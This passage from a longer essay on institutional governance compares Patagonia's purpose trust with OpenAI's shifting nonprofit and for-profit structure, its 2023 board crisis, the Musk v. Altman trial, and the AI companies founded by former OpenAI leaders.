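Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, considered selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange, but decided that neither would protect its environmental aims. In September 2022 he and his family gave it away instead. The voting shares, 2 percent of the total, went to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The nonvoting shares, the other 98 percent, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects land. The company was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay the collective the profits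 it did not need to reinvest, roughly $100 million a year.

The collective gets nearly all of Patagonia's profits but cannot run the company. Although the trust runs no campaigns, its votes let it approve or reject board members and any change to the company's legal charter. An executive who wanted to drop the environmental commitments, or a buyer who wanted the whole company, would therefore need the trust's consent.

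American tax law helps explain why Patagonia did not copy Carlsberg's ownership structure. Since 1969 the United States has heavily taxed most private foundations that hold more than about 20 percent of a business. The Holdfast Collective is a different kind of nonprofit. It may own companies and spend money on politics, but its donors get no tax deduction. The Chouinards paid about $17.5 million in tax on the shares they gave to the trust.

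A purpose trust holds property for an aim rather than for people, and English judges long refused to recognize one unless the aim was charitable. In the leading case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved. Sir William Grant held that the gift was too broad to be a charity and failed as a trust because there must be "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance."

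The reason is that trustees could do as they liked with the property if nobody could take them to court. Suppose the founder of the vaccine laboratory puts its shares in a trust "to keep the laboratory working on diseases of the poor", but the trust does not meet the legal definition of a charity. If the trustees later voted to make skin cream instead, the patients could not sue because they are not beneficiaries, and the attorney general could not because the trust is not a charity.

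Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, a person named in the trust document can enforce a noncharitable purpose trust, and a court can appoint someone if the document names nobody. This person, often called an enforcer or protector, can demand accounts and ask a judge to stop or replace the trustees. An enforcer who is a friend of the trustees, or who has no money for lawyers, may never use these powers. The model law limits such trusts to 21 years, but Delaware and several other states let them last indefinitely.

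Patagonia's trust has a short record. By early 2024 the Holdfast Collective had given away more than $70 million, so the money was going where the family intended. The veto has not been publicly tested. When Patagonia announced the arrangement, it said the Chouinard family would elect and oversee the trust's leaders, so the trust's record does not yet show what happens when people who never knew the founders must choose between the purpose and the company's growth.

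### Votes, profits and the right to sue

| | Danish industrial foundation | Ben & Jerry's | Patagonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes the controlling shares | The foundation's board | Unilever, now Magnum | The purpose trust |
| Who receives the profits | The foundation and any other shareholders | Unilever, now Magnum | The Holdfast Collective |
| Who chooses the guardians of the purpose | Usually the foundation's board or an outside body | The independent directors, until the dispute of 2025 | The Chouinard family |
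| Who can enforce the purpose | A public authority | Largely the company, which its owner controls | An enforcer named in the trust or appointed by a court |

All of these arrangements entrust the purpose to people who cannot profit from abandoning it. The Danish foundations and Patagonia's trust also have enough votes to replace the company's directors, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did, so they don't need to go to court if the directors drift from the purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation similarly have the power to appoint company directors.

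Ben & Jerry's independent directors could appoint only one another, and they depended on the owner to elect them. They could mostly only block business decisions, which is of little use to a board that wants the company to make public statements. When the owner changed the rules, their remaining protection was a lawsuit, and someone else had the right to bring most of the claims.

Even when guardians have the votes, someone outside needs the right to sue them, because guardians can drift from the purpose. That outsider, whether a public authority, an attorney general or a named enforcer, also needs the money and the interest to sue. For years, the Ben & Jerry's directors were willing to sue but lacked the legal right. The law provides for an enforcer of Patagonia's trust, but nobody yet knows how willing one will be to act.

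## Did OpenAI's mission stay with OpenAI?

OpenAI, the San Francisco organization that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, moved its work into a company and now has a foundation that appoints the company's board. At different times its directors, its staff and its largest early donor have each claimed to be defending its mission against others there. In most of the splits described so far, the two sides ended up in different buildings. At OpenAI the name, most of the staff and the technology stayed together, so the dispute is about whether the purpose stayed with them.

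### The founding documents

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. They agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology. A federal judge listed these among the undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

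OpenAI's legal charter, its 2015 certificate of incorporation, is brief and does not mention safety. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the certificate. The corporation's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source" it "when applicable". The certificate prohibits private gain and makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes. Elsewhere in the filing, OpenAI described its work as research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI.

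The bylaws in the same filing made the directors the corporation's only members. As members, they elected directors, could remove them with or without cause, and voted on any change to the certificate or sale of substantially all the assets. Like the old trustees of Dartmouth College, they answered to no shareholders and chose their own successors. Musk and Altman were two of the three directors in 2017.

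The directors had legal authority and the researchers had the capacity to do the work, but it was less clear who had practical control, because one director, Musk, was also paying many of the bills. He gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In September Musk wrote that the others should either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

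Brockman's private notes from that November show that the assurances had settled little. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B Corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until 2020. His influence had depended on the prospect of further funding, so he gave up most of it by leaving.

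Two months after Musk's departure, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a policy statement with no legal force of its own. It defines the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and adds that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. OpenAI also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

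OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and nobody outside the company could sue over that judgment. In that respect the promise resembled the one Redis made about its license in the same year. But keeping it would have required OpenAI to give up a great deal, and few companies have promised to help a competitor win.

OpenAI also began to qualify its commitment to openness. In 2016 it had told the tax authorities that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the OpenAI Charter, it wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The directors later amended the certificate, which now gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and no longer includes the sentence about open source.

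### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. The nonprofit then moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed, and all of its employees, into the new company. The bylaws required only the directors to vote on such a transfer.

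The transfer separated OpenAI's charter, people and assets, as a walkout usually does, although nobody had left. The nonprofit kept the charter and the right to control the company, while the company had the people and most of the assets. Blue Cross of California had made a similar arrangement in 1993. OpenAI's nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors and staff had received a capped amount, which was "north of $250 billion" according to testimony quoted in the order on FindLaw.

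A year earlier, Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talented researchers so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested anyway, in three large installments.

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
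|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The $60 billion limit, rising by 20 percent a year, would have doubled in about four years and reached about $372 billion after ten increases. The 2023 terms therefore limited Microsoft's return only if OpenAI paid it out fairly soon. Musk's side later called OpenAI's profit cap illusory.

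The 2019 deal also conflicted with the certificate as the founders had written it. Microsoft got an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source. The license may not have broken the certificate, which only required OpenAI to seek to publish its technology "when applicable". Still, the decision shows that in practice OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers more than it needed to publish. OpenAI did not give up openness entirely, and in August 2025 it released the weights of two models for anyone to use.

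Microsoft also became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the company, and it built the supercomputers that trained their models. The nonprofit's directors still had the legal right to run everything, but the company could not train its next model without Microsoft. By February 2022 Altman was sharing restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was the risk of private benefit, which US tax law forbids a charity to confer on insiders. The nonprofit's board still had that control, and used it, before any restructuring took it away.

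### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members voted to dismiss him: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed as the board's chair, resigned the same day.

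By late Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to join the two men there unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both of them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed, about the same proportion as the thirty-seven of forty who left the invented laboratory. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

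Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft helped arrange Altman's return, according to The Republic.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lacked practical control because OpenAI's capacity would have left with its staff. In Hart and Moore's terms, the staff's outside option was nearly as good as staying. The eight who left Shockley had to build new furnaces, and Anthropic's founders had to replace their chips and models, but OpenAI's staff would have gone to Microsoft, which already ran their computers and held licenses to their technology. The nonprofit would have kept its charter and its claim on future profits, but its company would have had very few employees.

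The staff's motives are harder to establish. On one reading, they were defending the mission. They wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The directors had given the public no evidence against Altman, and if nearly everyone left, OpenAI could no longer build safe AGI. A mass move to Microsoft would also have put the work under a company with no duty to humanity. But someone who cared only about the mission could still have signed the letter, hoping never to carry out the threat.

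On the other reading, the employees were defending the company's value. They held units tied to OpenAI's profits, and investors were about to buy some of them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale at risk. The letter also complained that the board had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The staff cited this as proof that the board was unfit, but the OpenAI Charter supports the board's position, since it treats the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it.

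The signatures don't show which motive the employees had, because either would have led them to sign. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so roughly half of those who received the letter had joined that year, after ChatGPT made the company famous. By Schneider's account of hiring, these recruits would have been drawn to a successful product company, and fewer of them would have come for a nonprofit laboratory. The threat also counts against the purest version of the first reading, because the signers proposed to continue the work at Microsoft, where no charitable board could have stopped a dangerous project.

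The directors' silence weakened their case at the time. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The new board hired a law firm to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusions. The firm found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Toner and McCauley gave their side again as witnesses in 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Even a board with a sound reason would have faced the same letter, because it had no other way to keep the staff.

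The nonprofit's legal powers did not change that week. Its directors could still dismiss a chief executive, but everyone now knew what might follow if they did. Over the next year, several of the employees most concerned with safety resigned, including both leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, points out that OpenAI described the nonprofit's future work as charity "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". The result would have resembled the Blue Cross conversions, with an independent business and a well-funded foundation that made grants. The critics argue that the company's directors would at best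 have had to balance the mission against the shareholders' interests.

After objections from former employees, charities and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The recapitalization took effect on October 28, 2025, under conditions negotiated by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. All shareholders now held ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

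| Owner | Share of the company | Value in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. It said it would begin by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

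Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit received nothing until investors and staff had received their capped returns, and everything after that. If the caps total $250 billion, the bottom of the range in OpenAI's testimony, the nonprofit would have received *V* − 250 billion dollars from a total payout of *V* billion. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26*V* billion. The two amounts are equal when *V* = 250 ÷ 0.74, or about $338 billion. If the company pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit gets $78 billion instead of $50 billion. If it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion instead of $750 billion.

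Larger caps would make the exchange look better for the nonprofit. With caps of $500 billion, the break-even point rises to about $676 billion, and Microsoft's cap was due to grow every year. The warrant helps the nonprofit if the company does extremely well, while any sale of new shares to investors reduces its 26 percent. In every case, the new arrangement pays the nonprofit sooner and more reliably, but gives up most of the money if AGI makes OpenAI enormously valuable, which is the case the caps existed for. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, that a cap on returns kept it from trying to "capture value without bound" and deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

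The nonprofit did well compared with those in earlier conversions. The California Wellness Foundation received shares without votes and could not intervene when a merger failed. The OpenAI Foundation received a large stake and the power to appoint the company's directors, which makes it more like the foundations that control Danish companies. One important difference is that OpenAI has to raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors, which a company such as a brewery usually does not. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and it was moving toward a public offering.

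On the three tests, the Foundation has legal authority over the company, the company has the capacity, and practical control is as uncertain as it was before November 2023, because the Foundation has not used its power against management. The company depends less on Microsoft now that it has other suppliers of computing power, but more on investors in general.

### Changes of wording

While the shares were changing hands, OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax filing, and OpenAI changed its description six times in nine years, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). In its 2022 and 2023 filings, OpenAI described a goal of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, it described its mission in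 one sentence, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new version no longer mentions safety, as Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

The deletion of "safely" from the mission in OpenAI's tax filing is weaker evidence than the headlines about it suggest. The new sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 OpenAI Charter, which also has a section on long-term safety. "Safely" had been in the filing's mission sentence for only two years, although earlier filings had also mentioned safe AI. A description in a tax filing doesn't bind the directors as the certificate of incorporation does, and the 2015 certificate never mentioned safety. Still, someone chose the shorter version, which dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return when OpenAI was seeking investors who expected a return.

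A more substantial change came on April 26, 2026, when OpenAI published new principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission in the same words and lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This commits OpenAI to much less, because it does not specify what would trigger collaboration or promise to let anyone else go first.

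Altman gave no reason for leaving out the promise. He came closest to an explanation in the paragraph on adaptability, where he wrote that OpenAI is now a much larger force in the world and must be ready to change its positions as it learns more. His example was GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019, a worry he called misplaced. He dropped the most demanding of OpenAI's principles without comment, even though he also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

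Euronews (2026), which compared the two texts, pointed to a post on Altman's personal blog that month as a possible reason for the change. Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one would have the ring. If so, the concern may have been that a promise to assist the leading project would help one organization reach AGI, when someone who fears concentrated power might prefer several competitors. But the 2018 promise was meant to prevent a race in which nobody has time for safety precautions, and more competitors would do nothing to slow that race.

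OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise. The OpenAI Charter, which contains it, was still on the company's website in June 2026, and OpenAI had agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to keep publishing it. But OpenAI's newer statement of principles, which is also current, omits the promise. In February 2023, OpenAI had told the public that its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome, citing both the promise and a cap on returns that was gone three years later.

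Through all this the sentence about benefiting all of humanity has hardly changed, partly because it is so broad. Altman can read it as a reason to give powerful tools to as many people as possible, and Musk as a reason to publish the technology and earn nothing from it. The directors of 2023 could read it as a reason to risk the company. Perrow's remark about official goals applies here, since nearly everyone can accept the sentence until somebody has to spend money on it.

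Kerr's method of looking at what an organization rewards gives a more definite answer. Since 2019 OpenAI has paid its staff partly in claims on the company's value, and Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Rewards of that size mean that the people doing the work now gain more from the company's growth than from any other part of the mission. They do not prove that anyone at OpenAI has stopped caring about safety, and OpenAI could hardly have competed for researchers without them.

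### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in August 2024, a year after starting a competing AI company, xAI. He claimed he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, and asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and remove Altman from the board. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

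In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She thought the question of whether a charitable trust existed could go either way, and offered an early trial, which Musk's lawyer accepted, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue. California's older rule left enforcement of charitable trusts to the attorney general, but the state's supreme court relaxed it in 1964 to admit others with a special interest, such as trustees. In a later case, an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship in heart surgery that the donor had funded. The university had failed to meet the donor's conditions about whom it could appoint. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case and on a 2012 restatement of trust law, which lists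 the creator of a trust among those who may enforce it. The ruling gave Musk standing to sue, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's largely lacked.

OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had donated through intermediaries, mostly funds that hold a donor's money and pass it to charities on the donor's advice. Donors to such funds get an immediate tax deduction and give up ownership of the money. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the funds had made the gifts on Musk's advice, and that a stricter rule would leave many charitable gifts with nobody to enforce their terms.

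The central dispute was whether Musk's gifts had terms. A donation for a hospital's general purposes creates no trust, while a donation to it for medical research can create one. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general work. Musk said he had attached his two conditions. The judge found enough evidence on each side to require a trial.

The Free Church case of 1904 shows why a court might have found this question hard. Lord Halsbury would have looked for the principle on which the founders had asked for money, and the emails about a nonprofit that would own its technology may well show it. Lord Lindley would have asked what a donor could see in the governing documents. Musk was a director under bylaws that let the directors vote on changes to the certificate, and the certificate required open source only "when applicable". He could hardly claim surprise that the board might use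 its powers. He could still reply that the certificate had irrevocably dedicated the property to the nonprofit's purposes.

The jury never reached these questions. The three-week trial in Oakland ended on May 18, 2026, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the threshold question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted the verdict. She said substantial evidence supported it and she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

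The time limits were counted back from the dates Musk filed his claims. The American Bazaar gives the cutoffs as August 5, 2021, for the first claim, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third. A claim failed if the harm had happened before its cutoff and Musk knew or should have known of it. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, that Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit company in 2018, and that OpenAI announced it in 2019. Musk answered that the change was gradual and that he could not have known its extent until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which in his account removed the profit caps. The record gave him some support, since nobody had shown that Altman told him about the size of the cap or the transfer of nearly all the intellectual property.

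William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the verdict substantive and told reporters that Musk had saved his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. He called the verdict technical and pointed out that there was no finding on breach of trust. He is right about that, since no court has decided whether OpenAI's assets were subject to Musk's conditions or whether its leaders broke them. The jurors heard the evidence about the mission, but their verdict does not show what they made of it.

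The case also shows that a purpose is hard to enforce when it changes in small steps. Musk could have sued at the first step, in 2019, but he would have had to argue that a capped-profit subsidiary controlled by a nonprofit already betrayed the mission. A donor who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. Officials had more latitude in the Blue Cross cases, where several attorneys general reopened completed deals.

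Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. To get a ruling on the mission, he would have to persuade the appeals court that the jury was wrong about the dates and then win a new trial.

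## Did the people who left OpenAI take its mission with them?

By the time Musk lost in court, he was one of several former OpenAI leaders who had started their own AI companies. Dario Amodei and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. None of these companies got OpenAI's charter, models or name. If any of them carries on OpenAI's mission, it does so through its people, the promises they made and what they have done since.

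### The promises of 2015

OpenAI's founders announced their aims on December 11, 2015, in a statement that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces. They wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. They would encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. They also thought AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

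In that sentence, safety sets the limit on sharing. Musk's case against OpenAI relied on the part about sharing, while Anthropic's founders cared most about the last word, "safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website no longer includes that word. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it from the site, with "safely", a day after the announcement. The version there now, OpenAI (2015), ends at "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and still has the original date, with no note of a change.

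### Anthropic

In December 2020, Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and six others announced at a staff video meeting that they were leaving. One of them, the policy director Jack Clark, typed in the chat that he loved everyone, and then their screens went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops. Kevin Roose reported this in The Atlantic after interviewing more than 150 people. Two Chinese articles retell his account at length: 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) and 龙玥's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

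Roose traces the quarrel to 2017, when OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from the United States and other major powers in return for rights to future AGI. Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. During the negotiations over Microsoft's first investment, Amodei wanted to protect the OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a safer project that was ahead. A sale of OpenAI was the likeliest way to keep that promise, so he asked for a contract that gave Microsoft no veto over one. He came to believe that Altman had misled him about the negotiations. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

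By 2019 Amodei was telling colleagues that commercial pressure could undo any progress OpenAI had made on safety. His last condition for staying was that the safety team he led should have the power to stop a product release, and OpenAI refused.

The break was over power and credit as well as safety, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Decoder, which summarized the same reporting, found plenty of support in it for the safety explanation, along with personal slights between Amodei and Greg Brockman. Some people at OpenAI thought Amodei used safety to claim authority over decisions. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied part of the usual story, that he left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and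 pursue your own, which is a smaller claim than having taken OpenAI's mission with him.

OpenAI and Anthropic's founders negotiated over how many employees could leave, how long each side would avoid recruiting the other's staff, and whether the founders could take internal research. OpenAI gave the founders a few weeks to invite colleagues, after which Anthropic could not recruit there for a year. About a dozen colleagues left with Amodei and his sister Daniela, according to Neuron Makers' *The Schism*.

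OpenAI kept GPT-3, the large language model that Amodei's group had helped build, and those who left lost access to Microsoft's supercomputers. At their first meeting, a few hours after OpenAI locked their laptops, the seven had to work out where to find chips, data and money. They wanted to use the name Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before they know how to tame one, but someone else had the web address.

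The people who left took their knowledge with them. Amodei's team had shown that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, and had developed a method of training models on human feedback. Losing the GPT-3 weights therefore hurt them less than losing a breeding line of flies hurts a biologist, because a language model is out of date within a year or two and they knew how to train the next one.

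The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic planned a company of about 50 people and estimated that AGI would cost $10 billion. They set it up as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and closed the first day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value has since fallen toward $1 trillion (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). The seven founders still act together through a jointly owned company that holds just over half of the general shareholder vote.

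### xAI

Musk said he left OpenAI's board in 2018 because of a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit that would counter Google, but that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The next month he incorporated xAI in Nevada.

Only a few of the eleven people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had worked at OpenAI. Most came from Google, its subsidiary DeepMind or other employers. Kyle Kosic, who had worked at OpenAI, returned there in 2024, and by February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left the company.

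Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that its filed purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. That wording comes from the state's statute and could apply to any business. The law also required a yearly public report, checked against an outside standard. In May 2024 xAI gave up the status without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI in a California court for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He later dropped that case and sued in federal court. A year after xAI gave up the status, his lawyers were still describing it in court filings as a public benefit corporation.

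Musk merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk has partly practiced the openness he accuses OpenAI of lacking. xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model two weeks after he first sued OpenAI, and those of Grok 2.5 in 2025, when it already had newer models.

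### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman and then signing the letter that demanded his return. In his farewell he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But before the dismissal he had privately told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*.

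A month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple. The company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and would work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that it would do nothing else until it had built one (repeated in Global Village Space). Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not explained how investors would earn a return, or whether the company would cap that return, as OpenAI then did.

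Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion by the spring of 2025, although it sold nothing. Gross left for Meta that summer, after Meta tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever acknowledged that the plan might change, because the world may need to see powerful AI in use to prepare for it.

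Murati did not publicly criticize OpenAI when she left in September 2024. She said she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, opened the following February with about thirty people. Roughly two thirds came from OpenAI, including Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's 2015 founders. The company is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders promised to publish papers and code often and to build AI that people could adapt to their own needs. They raised $2 billion within five months, before releasing a product, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*.

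The company then lost people, as OpenAI had. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder, left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI hired back Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Fortune (2026) reported that Murati told her staff the company had dismissed Zoph. According to The Decoder, unnamed sources accused him of misconduct, and OpenAI replied that it did not share Murati's concerns. A company whose main asset is a team of researchers is as vulnerable to losing them as their previous employer was, especially while a richer rival still wants to hire them.

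### What each group kept

By the strictest test, a company carries on OpenAI's mission only if it has kept every promise OpenAI made in 2015. Neither OpenAI nor any of the four companies passes this test.

| Promise of 2015 | Anthropic | xAI | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: publish research and code, share patents | Publishes research but keeps its main models closed | Released the weights of two older models | No promise | Promised to publish papers and code |
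| No need for a financial return | Dropped | Dropped | Partly kept, against "short-term" pressure only | Dropped |
| Benefit to humanity as a whole | Kept, in its legal purpose | General benefit purpose dropped in 2024 | Founding statement names no beneficiary | Kept in part, as a public benefit corporation |
| Safety as a limit on sharing | Kept and made central | Not in its legal purpose | Kept and made central | Kept, as one aim among several |

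Freedom from financial pressure has fared worst. In 2015, OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's prospectus. Anthropic can pay for these only by selling a great deal of AI. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to keeping the promise because it has no sales to protect, but its investors presumably expect to be repaid, and nobody outside the company knows on what terms.

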